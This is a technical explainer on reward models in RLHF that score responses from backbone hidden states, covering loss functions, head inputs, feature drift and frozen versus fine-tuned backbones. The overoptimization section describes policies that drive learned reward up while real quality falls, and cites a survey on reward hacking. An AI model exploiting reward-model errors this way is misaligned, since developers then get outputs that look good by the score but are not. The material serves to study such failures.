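# Reward models that read hidden states: a frozen reference model's features or the policy's own

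## What is a reward model that reads hidden states?

A reward model gives a language model's answer a numerical score, which is higher for answers that people would like better. Developers use these scores to train language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models are language models with the last component replaced. A large network processes the prompt and the answer, and a small added part turns the network's internal numbers, called hidden states, into a score. The large network can be a separate one built for the purpose, a fixed copy of the language model being trained, or that language model itself, whose hidden states change at every update.

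### Hidden states and the reward head

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The vector is typically a few thousand numbers long. At the top of the stack, the unembedding layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Most language models work from left to right, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt and answer, and most reward models use that state as their input.

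Remove the unembedding layer, put in a component with a single output, and the language model has the architecture of a reward model. OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The general form is

r(x, y) = g(f(x, y))

where x is the prompt and y the response. The function f is the backbone, the large network that produces the hidden states, and g is the reward head, the small part that turns them into a score. Whatever f passes to g goes by the name of features. In the most common version, which Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write out, f returns the last token's top-layer hidden state h and g is a list of weights w, one per number in h. The score is the weighted sum h · w.

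A vector computed to predict the next token does not obviously carry information about how good an answer is. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tested whether it does in Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They compared the hidden states at five depths for 100 responses that annotators had preferred and 100 that annotators had rejected. Two responses with the same label had more similar hidden states, on average, than two with different labels, and the gap widened in deeper layers. This is encouraging, but it is an average over many prompts, and a reward head must rank two answers to the same prompt, which is harder.

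### From preference pairs to scores

Annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, so the training data usually consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. In an example from Huo and colleagues, the prompt asks what mitochondria do in a cell. Response A calls them the powerhouses of the cell. Response B is longer and wrongly says they build proteins from messenger RNA. An open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored A at 1.23 and B at −0.92.

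To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives it in two steps. Give every item a positive strength p, and let the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j be its share of the total:

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Then write each strength as p = e^r, where r can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

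P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the mitochondria answers the gap is 2.15, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 90%.

The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change them, so a score of 1.23 means nothing by itself.

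Fitting the reward model means choosing weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss for a pair is close to zero when the chosen response leads by a wide margin and 0.69 when the two scores tie. When the rejected response leads by a wide margin, the loss grows roughly in proportion to that lead. Training adjusts the head, and the backbone too if the developers allow it, to lower the average loss over all pairs.

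Suppose the backbone produces only two numbers per response, and that the first rises with accuracy and the second with padding. Real hidden states seldom separate qualities this clearly. Response A has features (2.0, 0.5), response B has features (1.0, 1.5), and the head's weights are (0.8, −0.4).

- Score of A: 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4
- Score of B: 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.2
- Probability that a person prefers A: σ(1.4 − 0.2) = σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77

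The loss on this pair is 0.26 if the annotator chose A and 1.46 if the annotator chose B. Training changes the weights more in the second case.

### The training loop

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on good example answers. They keep one copy of the result fixed as the reference model and continue training another, the policy. After fitting a reward model on preference pairs, they repeat a cycle in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In Huang and colleagues' dialogue experiments, each step used 64 prompts with eight responses each, and the update compared each response's score with the average of the other seven.

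The update also includes a penalty for leaving the reference model. The whole objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

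This objective has an exact solution, which shows how strongly the optimal policy depends on the reward model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) writes the optimal policy as each response's probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If responses A and B from the earlier example are the only two possible and are equally probable under the reference model, the optimal policy produces A 77% of the time with β = 1, 92% of the time with β = 0.5, and practically always with β = 0.1. A mistake in the scores goes through the same exponential, so a modest error on a high-scoring response can do more damage than its size suggests.

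### Distribution shift and overoptimization

The reward model is trained on responses collected before the policy's training began. As the policy changes, it writes different responses, so the reward model has to score texts unlike those it was trained on. This mismatch is called distribution shift. Prompts can also shift, when users ask for different things than the annotators saw, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyzes the two effects separately. The shift that comes from the policy is harder to handle because training itself produces it, by steering the policy toward whatever scores highly, including responses whose high scores are errors.

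Overoptimization is the result when this goes too far: the learned reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As they optimized a policy against a small model's scores, the gold score first climbed and then dropped. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score in their reinforcement learning runs followed

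R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty weight above). The formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The KL penalty did not buy a better gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this finding depends on the training settings.

A policy can safely move further when its reward model is trained on more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit in a simplified model and conclude that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The predicted dependence on data closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion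 parameters. However, those experiments picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new human feedback as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but the gains shrink with each round. Retraining this way is also expensive, which is one reason to look for cheaper ways to keep a reward model up to date.

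### Whose features, frozen or moving, detached or attached

In the usual design, the backbone f is a separate network. Developers start from a copy of a language model and typically train both the backbone and the head on preference pairs, as Huo and colleagues describe, so the hidden states adapt to the task.

Taking the features from the reference model and training only the head requires less compute. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, note that experiments with linear rewards generally do this, using the final layer of the frozen fine-tuned model. Much of the theory of preference training also assumes features that are fixed and known in advance. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use a frozen model for a narrower purpose, to reward a policy for retracting or correcting its own false claims. The reward comes from probes, which are small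 classifiers trained to detect one property. During training, these probes run on the original model's hidden states, not the policy's.

The remaining source of hidden states is the current policy. R2M, a system by Huang and colleagues, feeds the policy's last-layer hidden states into the reward model at every training step. It is a hybrid because the reward model keeps its own backbone and mixes that backbone's features with the policy's before the head computes a score.

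Whether the features are frozen is a separate question from which model they come from, and "frozen" needs to specify a stage of training. A separate backbone changes while it learns from preference pairs, then normally stays fixed while the policy trains. The reference model stays fixed during both stages. The policy's own features are the only ones that necessarily change during the policy's training. Developers can keep training the head on top of a frozen backbone, or leave the head fixed while the features beneath it change.

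The last choice is how the update treats a score that comes from the policy's own hidden states. It can treat the score as a plain number (a detached score), or it can let gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight, pass back through the score (an attached score), so that training alters the hidden states directly. This choice doesn't arise with a reference model or a separate backbone, because the policy's weights play no part in scoring a given text. Even when the score is detached, each update changes the policy's weights, and the hidden states change with them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) states that "detachment does not freeze the reader", though people easily confuse a detached score with frozen features.

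This movement, in which the hidden states for the same text change, is called feature drift. It differs from distribution shift, in which the texts themselves change. Huang and colleagues ran identical prompts and responses through the policy at four points in its training, from step 60 to step 240, and found markedly different hidden states. In the two-number example, suppose that some updates move response A's features from (2.0, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.0) and response B's from (1.0, 1.5) to (1.2, 1.2). With the old weights, A now scores 0.8 and B scores 0.48, so the predicted preference for A drops from 77% to 58% even though the text of both responses is unchanged.

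A frozen backbone always produces the same features for the same text, so a head fitted once gives that text the same score throughout training, and scores from early and late in training are comparable. But if the policy begins to write in ways that the reference model represents poorly, or that the head's preference pairs didn't cover, the scores can become wrong and the features will not adjust. The policy's own features do adjust, since they come from the network that writes the responses. However, the head's weights may no longer fit those features after the next update, in which case developers have to refit the head or accept that its scores will drift.

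## What should the head read from the prompt and the response, and when does a difference help?

A backbone with 32 layers computes 8,000 hidden states for a 50-token prompt and a 200-token response. The reward head needs one input of fixed length, so developers must choose which token positions and layers to use and how to combine the vectors. The three most common candidates are the state at the prompt's last token (h_x), the state at the response's last token (h_y), and the difference h_y − h_x. A linear head ranks two answers to the same prompt identically whether it reads h_y or the difference, and a larger head that already receives h_x and h_y gains no new functions from the difference, even though the difference seems to isolate what the response added.

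### Token positions and layers

Because the model processes tokens from left to right, h_y can depend on the whole prompt as well as the whole response. The same response will therefore generally have a different h_y after a different prompt. But h_x cannot depend on the tokens that follow it, so all responses to a prompt share the same h_x.

Reading both states requires no extra pass through the backbone. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) notes that one pass over the prompt and the finished text reproduces the state the model had at each position while generating.

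*Would I Lie To You?* (2024) adds a reward head to an ordinary language model. It starts from the usual input, the last layer's state at the final token, and tries three treatments before the weighted sum: leaving the state unchanged, passing it through one small learned layer, and passing it through a larger block. *OR Else* (2026) trains a typical small head, with one hidden layer, on the final-token state of a frozen Llama model with a billion parameters. After training on 8,000 preference pairs, the head correctly ranked only 60–61% of pairs from its own training data. The last state can contain information about the prompt and the response in a form that a small head can't use.

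The main alternative is to average the states over tokens. With a linear head, this is equivalent to scoring each token and averaging the scores, so a single bad sentence affects the score less in a long answer than in a short one. A last-token head instead depends on the backbone to have carried information about that sentence forward to the last token.

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of correct reasoning at every layer. It measured the distance between the average state change for correct solutions and the average for incorrect ones. This distance grew with depth and typically peaked in the final layers. Raw distances also grow when the vectors get longer, so the trend alone is weak evidence, but the paper's plots also show the two groups overlapping in early layers and separating later. A head can read several layers at once, but this makes its input longer. The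 algebra below applies to layers as well as positions.

### With a linear head, the prompt cancels

Take a linear head with weights w that reads the prompt-response difference. Its scores for responses A and B to the same prompt are

score(A) = w · (h_A − h_x) = w · h_A − w · h_x

score(B) = w · (h_B − h_x) = w · h_B − w · h_x

Subtract the second from the first, and the term w · h_x drops out:

score(A) − score(B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

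A head that reads only the response state has the same gap. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap, so the two heads also have the same predicted probabilities, the same loss on every pair and the same best weights.

The two-number example from the previous section shows this. Response A has features (2.0, 0.5), response B has (1.0, 1.5), and the weights w are (0.8, −0.4). Let the prompt's state h_x be (1.5, 0.5), so w · h_x = 1.0.

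- Reading the response state, the head gives A 1.4 and B 0.2.
- Reading the difference, it gives A 0.4 and B −0.8.

Every score falls by 1.0. The gap stays at 1.2, and the predicted preference for A stays at 77%.

Giving a linear head h_x as a separate input fails for the same reason. The head's weights on h_x contribute equally to the scores of A and B, so the comparison data give those weights no gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule as a proposition that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that such a term also doesn't affect the ideal result of policy training with a KL penalty. It multiplies the unnormalized probability of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

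The prompt term matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. A head that reads the difference and a head that reads h_y can give different results, even with identical weights, if the developer discards every response that scores below zero or rescales rewards using the average over a batch of prompts.

### An appended difference adds no new functions

A multilayer head can use the prompt's state, because its hidden units combine h_x and h_y before a nonlinear step, and the contribution of h_x then no longer cancels. Developers who supply both states sometimes append the difference as a third input. The first layer then computes

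W₁h_x + W₂h_y + W₃(h_y − h_x)

Collecting terms gives

(W₁ − W₃)h_x + (W₂ + W₃)h_y

This is a first layer that receives only h_x and h_y, with different weights. All later layers get the same numbers, so the two heads compute the same score. Conversely, setting W₃ to zero turns any two-input head into a three-input one. The two designs can therefore represent the same functions with the same number of hidden units.

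To check this with single numbers, let h_x = 3 and h_y = 5, so the difference h_y − h_x is 2. With weights of 0.2 on h_x, 0.5 on h_y and 0.7 on the difference, the first layer's sum is 0.6 + 2.5 + 1.4 = 4.5. Merging the difference's weight into the other two gives −0.5 for h_x and 1.2 for h_y, and the sum is still −1.5 + 6.0 = 4.5.

Training can still end somewhere else. Suppose the most useful hidden unit computes h_y − h_x. Without the third input, it needs weights −1 and 1, whose squares add up to 2. With it, the weights −1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 compute the same thing, and their squares add up to only 2/3. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore charges a third as much for the difference. It charges the same as before for the sum h_x + h_y, because the third input is no help there. Plain gradient descent has a matching bias and learns the difference component three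 times as fast at the same learning rate. (Optimizers that rescale each weight's step change that factor.)

Appending the difference thus builds into the head, before training, an assumption that differences are likely to matter. If that assumption is right, it could help when there are few preference pairs. Appending the difference also adds a third block of first-layer weights.

### What a difference alone leaves out

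Giving the head only the difference between the two states restricts what it can compute. If the head computes g(h_y − h_x), adding the same vector to h_x and h_y cannot change the score, however many layers g has. A head that receives both states does not have this restriction.

Suppose each state is a single number. Prompt P has state 0 and its two responses have states 1 and 2. Prompt Q has state 2 and its responses have states 3 and 4. Subtracting the prompt's state from each response's state gives differences of 1 and 2 for both prompts. If people prefer the first response to P and the second response to Q, no function of the difference can rank both pairs correctly. A function of the response's state h_y alone can, since it only has to put 1 above 2 and 4 above 3.

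The difference can also work where h_y alone fails. Suppose P has state 0 and Q has state 1, and both have responses at 1 and 2, with the same preferences as before. A head that reads only h_y fails because it would have to rank 1 both above and below 2. The differences are 1 and 2 for P and 0 and 1 for Q, so a function that peaks at 1 ranks both pairs correctly. This case should be rarer than the first, since h_y already depends on the prompt and two prompts seldom lead to identical response states. A multilayer head with both inputs can handle either case.

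Some other combinations do extend what a head can compute.

Multiplying h_x and h_y feature by feature lets a linear head rank the same two responses differently depending on the prompt. A linear head on h_x, h_y and their difference cannot do this if the two response states stay the same. For example, suppose the head gives each of two products a weight of 1, and response A's state minus response B's is (1, −1). A's score minus B's is then the prompt's first number minus its second, so A scores 1 higher for a prompt state of (1.5, 0.5) and B scores 1 higher for (0.5, 1.5). Multilayer heads often use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a head can approximate a product but not reproduce it exactly.

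**Absolute values.** Suppose the prompt's state h_x is 1 and three responses have states h_y of 0, 1.5 and 3. A linear head on h_y, or on h_y − h_x, always ranks 0 or 3 first. The score −|h_y − h_x| gives −1, −0.5 and −2, so it ranks 1.5 first. A ReLU head can compute an absolute value with two hidden units, so adding the absolute difference as an input saves units but doesn't let a wide enough head represent any new functions.

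**Separately normalized differences.** If each difference h_y − h_x is divided by its own length before a linear head reads it, the prompt's state no longer cancels when two responses are compared, because it affects the length. For example, say the head reads the first number of the result, and the two responses have states A = (3, 4) and B = (2, 0). When the prompt's state is (0, 0), A scores 0.6 and B scores 1, so B wins. When the prompt's state is (2, 4), A scores 1 and B scores 0, so A wins. Without the division, A would lead by 1 in both cases.

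### A direct test of token positions

In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared several of these inputs in a reward model for text, images and video. Their model places all candidate responses in one sequence and scores them in a single pass. They trained each version on the same 73,000 preference samples, with a two-layer head on a 4-billion-parameter backbone, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks.

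| What the head read | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Last token | 64.8 |
| Average over tokens | 64.6 |
| First and last token, side by side | 63.4 |
| First plus last token | 63.3 |
| First minus last token | 62.7 |

A head that receives both tokens side by side can compute everything a last-token head can, by setting the weights on the other token to zero. It can also compute their sum and difference. It still scored 1.4 points below the last token alone, so the gap must come from training rather than from what the head can compute. The extra inputs gave the head more ways to fit the training samples, but none of them improved its benchmark scores.

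The gaps between subtraction and the last token are small. On one image benchmark with 240 questions, subtraction picked the best of four responses 45.8% of the time, against 52.5% for the last token, a difference of 16 questions. On another benchmark, subtraction was half a point ahead. The head's activation function mattered more than the token position. Averages ranged from 60.5% to 64.8% depending on the activation function, and a purely linear head reached 64.0%.

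The experiment also differs from taking a prompt-response difference on a frozen model. Yang and colleagues' "first" token is the first token of the response, so its state varies between responses and doesn't cancel when two of them are compared. They also fine-tuned the backbone along with the head, so the backbone could learn to move whatever the head needs into the last token, something a frozen backbone can't do. The result is good evidence for using the last token by default in fine-tuned reward models, but weaker evidence about frozen features.

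### Pair differences and what the data cannot identify

A pair difference subtracts one response's features from another's, where both answer the same prompt. Write z for the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. For a linear head, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(w · h_c − w · h_r) = −log σ(w · z)

The fitted head depends only on the difference between the two states in each pair, so two datasets with the same differences give the same head, even if every underlying state is different. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this to Springall (1973), who reduced the problem to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features.

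The data therefore can't determine w along some directions of feature space. If a vector v satisfies v · z = 0 for every pair, then w and w + v have the same loss, and more pairs of the same kind won't distinguish them.

One source of such directions is anything that all responses to a prompt share. If a third feature records the prompt's topic, the third entry of every pair difference is zero, so the weight on topic could be anything. A constant added to all scores is likewise undetermined, because it cancels in every pair. Another source is features that always change together. Suppose all the pairs resemble the running example, with z = (1, −1), meaning that the chosen response is more accurate and has less padding. The weights (0.8, −0.4) and (1.2, 0) both give a gap of 1.2, so they fit the data equally well, although the first head penalizes padding and the second ignores it. If the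 policy starts to write responses that are both more accurate and more padded, a difference might be (1, 1). The first head then gives a gap of 0.4 and the second a gap of 1.2, so training on the second head's scores would not discourage padding.

The pair differences must span the whole feature space to identify every weight of a linear head. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes this condition as the usual one. A state with 4,096 numbers therefore needs at least 4,096 linearly independent pair differences, and many more for accurate weights when the labels are noisy. If the data don't identify a direction, the training method determines the component of w along it. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights only adds multiples of the pair differences, so that component stays at zero. In the example with z = (1, −1), gradient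 descent would reach (0.6, −0.6).

In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) work out how much data a linear head needs. They measure its squared error on the gaps between paired responses, so directions the data can't identify don't count. The best achievable error is proportional to d/n, for d features and n comparisons. If only k of the features matter, it falls to about k log(d/k)/n. For 4,096 features of which 50 matter, k log(d/k) is about 220, so, constants aside, a method that exploits this needs roughly a nineteenth of the comparisons for the same error. The saving requires that preferences depend on few features. Hidden states often spread one quality over many numbers, which would make the weights less sparse than the preferences.

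Developers can also choose pairs that fill in the missing directions. Because human labels cost more than generated responses, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many responses per prompt and labelling only the most informative pairs. The paper studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the same directions are unidentifiable in DPO. It proves that the choice of pairs affects the final policy through a single matrix, which records how much information the labelled pairs provide about each direction. In experiments with film reviews and dialogue data, choosing pairs by this criterion required fewer labels than common rules of thumb.

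Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts. The prompt terms then no longer cancel, so the topic weight in the example above becomes identifiable, and a head that reads the prompt-response difference is no longer equivalent to one that reads h_y. They see no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within a prompt, and argue on theoretical grounds that comparisons across prompts can be better. However, the annotator's task becomes stranger, because it can involve judging whether a good answer about mitochondria is better than a fair one about tax law.

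When annotators give numerical ratings, the head can be fitted to each rating directly or to the differences between ratings for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches. Fitting all the differences amounts to subtracting each prompt's average first. For ratings of 1, 2 and 6, for example, the squared pair differences add up to 42, which is three times the sum of squared deviations from the mean, 14. Subtracting the average removes any error that affects a whole prompt, such as a rater's harshness towards every answer to it, but it also removes information. If responses to one prompt have similar features, their differences are small and the noise is large by comparison. For linear heads, Lee and colleagues find that fitting differences works better when prompt-level errors are large, while fitting ratings directly can work better when those errors are small.

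### Principal components of pair differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the pair differences from 550,000 comparisons, using a fixed backbone. Each component has as many numbers as the hidden state, so it can serve as the weights of a linear head. The method gives developers thousands of heads that they can mix to suit a particular user, instead of one head trained to fit everybody's preferences on average.

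Their argument for PCA starts from the Bradley-Terry objective with a penalty λ on the squared weights. They centre the pair differences so that the mean is zero, approximate the gradient for small scores, set it to zero, and arrive at

Σw = (2λ/c) w

where Σ is the average of zzᵀ and c is a constant. This says that w is an eigenvector of Σ, which is to say a principal component. Luo and colleagues call the link approximate, but it is weaker than that. The constant comes from the expansion 1 − σ(t) ≈ 1/2 − t/4, so c is −1/4. The equation then requires a negative eigenvalue, which Σ cannot have, and the only solution is w = 0. Centring has removed the mean difference between chosen and rejected responses, and that is where the labels enter. Swapping the labels of a pair turns z into −z and leaves zzᵀ as it was. PCA therefore finds the ways in which paired responses differ most, regardless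 of which ones people preferred.

The case for the method rests on the experiments, which are more encouraging. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model as the backbone, the first component alone ranked 73.5% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 73.3% for a head trained on the same data. This is probably because the backbone had already been trained as a reward model, which would make its states vary most along a direction related to preference.

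Luo and colleagues then mixed 100 components using just five labelled examples for each quality they tested, such as humor or scientific rigor. Average accuracy on these qualities was 90.0%, against 71.4% for the single trained head. Mixing 100 random heads in the same way reached 84.8%, so much of the gain came from the five examples, which the single head didn't get. The components mattered more on a Gemma model that was tuned to follow instructions and not to score responses. There they reached 79.6%, against 74.6% for the single head and 63.0% for random heads. PCA on pair differences looks like a useful way to find candidate heads, as long as there is labelled data for selecting among them.

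### Changes in state over a chain of reasoning

The prompt term cancels only in comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Many probes instead label a single answer as correct or incorrect, using examples from many prompts. For these probes, subtracting the starting state can make a large difference.

Suppose that an easy problem starts at state 0 and a hard one at 10, and that correct reasoning adds 2 while incorrect reasoning adds 1. The correct answers end at 2 and 12, which average 7, and the incorrect ones end at 1 and 11, which average 6. A classifier that picks the nearer average labels the correct answer to the easy problem as incorrect and the incorrect answer to the hard problem as correct. The change from start to end is 2 for both correct answers and 1 for both incorrect ones, so it separates them.

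CLUE, Liang and colleagues' method, takes a frozen reasoning model's hidden states at every layer just before the reasoning begins and just after it ends. It subtracts the first set from the second, then averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. A new solution gets the label of the average closest to its own difference, so the method adds no trained weights.

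On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, CLUE correctly classified 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions as right or wrong. Only 45% of those solutions were right, so always answering "incorrect" would have scored 55%. CLUE classified 81.1% of a stronger 4-billion-parameter model's solutions correctly, but 79.2% of them were right, so it beat always answering "correct" by only 1.9 percentage points. CLUE can also select which attempts to include in a majority vote. With the smaller model, a vote over all 64 attempts at each problem solved 17 of the 30 problems (56.7%), while a vote over the 16 attempts that CLUE ranked highest solved 21 (70.0%).

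Liang and colleagues say they subtract because it "factors out prompt conditioning". They did not compare the change with the end state alone, so their results show that the change carries information about correctness, but not how much the subtraction contributed. Subtraction can affect even the ranking of answers to the same problem, because CLUE ranks by distance. Distance is not a linear function of the state, so the prompt term would not cancel as it does for a linear head.

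Other papers track the hidden state through the reasoning in more detail. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) divides the reasoning into segments, averages the states in each, and uses both the net change from the first segment to the last and the total movement along the way. If the state moves far and then returns to its starting point, the net change is small but the total movement is large. A head that reads only the first and last states could not compute the total movement, because it depends on the states in between. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures changes between successive tokens and between neighboring layers, and compares correct with incorrect runs.

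### Scores that ignore the prompt

A term that depends only on the prompt is harmless in same-prompt comparisons. A term that depends only on the response is not, because it differs between A and B and so affects the ranking. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the reward along this line:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here r₁ is the prompt-related reward and r₂ is the prompt-free reward, which does not change with the prompt. A general preference for long answers, for example, is part of r₂.

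In one experiment, an open reward model based on Llama 3 8B scored pairs of responses after their original prompts were replaced with others from the dataset. The gaps between the responses' scores stayed centred near their original values. The last hidden state can carry information about the prompt, but it had little effect on this model's scores. Preference training explains this, because each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning which responses look good in general.

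Mao and colleagues estimate the prompt-free part of a gap, Δr₂, by requiring that what remains should favor neither response on average over prompts:

average over x of σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂) = 1/2

The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a binary search finds Δr₂ without another model. Suppose two prompts are equally likely and the gap is 2.0 under one and 1.0 under the other. Then Δr₂ is 1.5, and the prompt accounts for only the remaining +0.5 and −0.5. If the gaps were 2.0 and −2.0, Δr₂ would be zero and the preference would depend entirely on the prompt. The average gives more weight to prompts that would plausibly have led to these two responses.

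They then changed the training to favor pairs with a small prompt-free gap and postpone the rest. In one test, they built a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time. A small reward model trained on it scored 50.6% on RewardBench with ordinary training and 55.8% with their method. In another, they added copies of existing pairs with the labels reversed, and justified each reversal by adding an instruction to the prompt to answer as briefly or at as much length as possible. A model that ignores prompts sees the same responses with opposite labels. With the added pairs, ordinary training scored 46.4%, down from 52.0% without them, while their method scored 51.6%. On 300,000 pairs from ordinary preference datasets, their method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 72% to 82%.

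Subtracting h_x from h_y would not have fixed this problem for a linear head. The h_x terms cancel, so the score gap between responses A and B is still w · (h_A − h_B), and the prompt affects it only as far as the backbone has already mixed the prompt into the response states. Using products of h_x and h_y, or giving both to a multilayer head, allows the prompt to change the ranking. Neither guarantees that it will, because a head that ignores the prompt can still fit most preference pairs. Mao and colleagues instead changed which pairs the model trains on and left the head's input as it was.

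## How good is a head on frozen features compared with a fully trained reward model?

A head on frozen features usually ranks fewer answer pairs correctly than a reward model whose backbone was also trained on preference data, typically by 1 to 8 percentage points. The gap narrows, and sometimes reverses, when there are only a few thousand preference pairs, when many labels are wrong, or when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Freezing the backbone limits the head to what the features already express, but training the backbone can damage features that were useful on unfamiliar prompts.

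### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Developers usually turn a language model into a reward model by attaching a new head with random weights, then training the head and the backbone together. The head's scores are meaningless at first, so the errors are large, and the updates that reduce them also change the backbone. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) showed how these changes can lower accuracy on unfamiliar data.

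Their theory covers a very simple network. The backbone multiplies an input x by a matrix B, and the head v takes a weighted sum of the result, so the score is v · Bx. With a squared error, every update to B is a sum of terms of the form

(error on x) × v xᵀ

with one term per training input. If a direction u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then xᵀu = 0 and Bu never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the others alone, while the head adapts to the changed features. The same head then gives wrong scores to unfamiliar inputs, whose features are still the old ones.

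Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the correct score is twice their sum. The pretrained backbone computes the sum, with weights (1, 1), so the features are ideal and the head only has to multiply by 2. All the training inputs are (1, 0), with a correct score of 2.

- If developers train only the head, its weight becomes 2. The unfamiliar input (0, 1) then scores 2, which is correct.
- If they train both parts, starting with a head weight of zero, the first backbone weight rises to 1.60 and the head's weight to 1.25. The product is 2, so the training error is zero. But the second backbone weight is still 1, so (0, 1) scores 1.25.
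- If they fit the head first and then train both parts, no error remains to correct, and the backbone keeps its good features.

Kumar and colleagues tested all three procedures on image classification, with ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar test sets. Training only the head gave an average accuracy of 83% on familiar images and 66% on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning everything raised the first figure to 85% but lowered the second to 59%. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning everything beat fine-tuning alone by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Stopping the fine-tuning early did not help.

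The damage occurs only when the pretrained features are good and the unfamiliar data differs substantially from the training data. With a weaker pretrained network, or with test images close to the training images, fine-tuning could do better even on the unfamiliar set.

### What a frozen backbone leaves out

Now suppose the pretrained weights are (1, 0.5) and the training inputs include both (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a correct score of 2. A head on the frozen feature can only rescale it, and the best multiplier is 2.4, which gives scores of 2.4 and 1.2. More examples of the same kind would not reduce this error, but training the backbone would remove it.

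This is underfitting, and it usually shows up as low accuracy on the training data itself, as with the small head in *OR Else*. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so a head has many more to use than in the example, but they may still lack the information needed to tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

A head on frozen features can also overfit if it has many inputs and few training pairs. Yao and colleagues trained a linear head on 2,048 features from a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which makes the head rely on a small subset of features, raised test accuracy by at least 3%. A baseline without a well-chosen penalty may therefore make frozen features look worse than they are.

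### The Generalizable Reward Model

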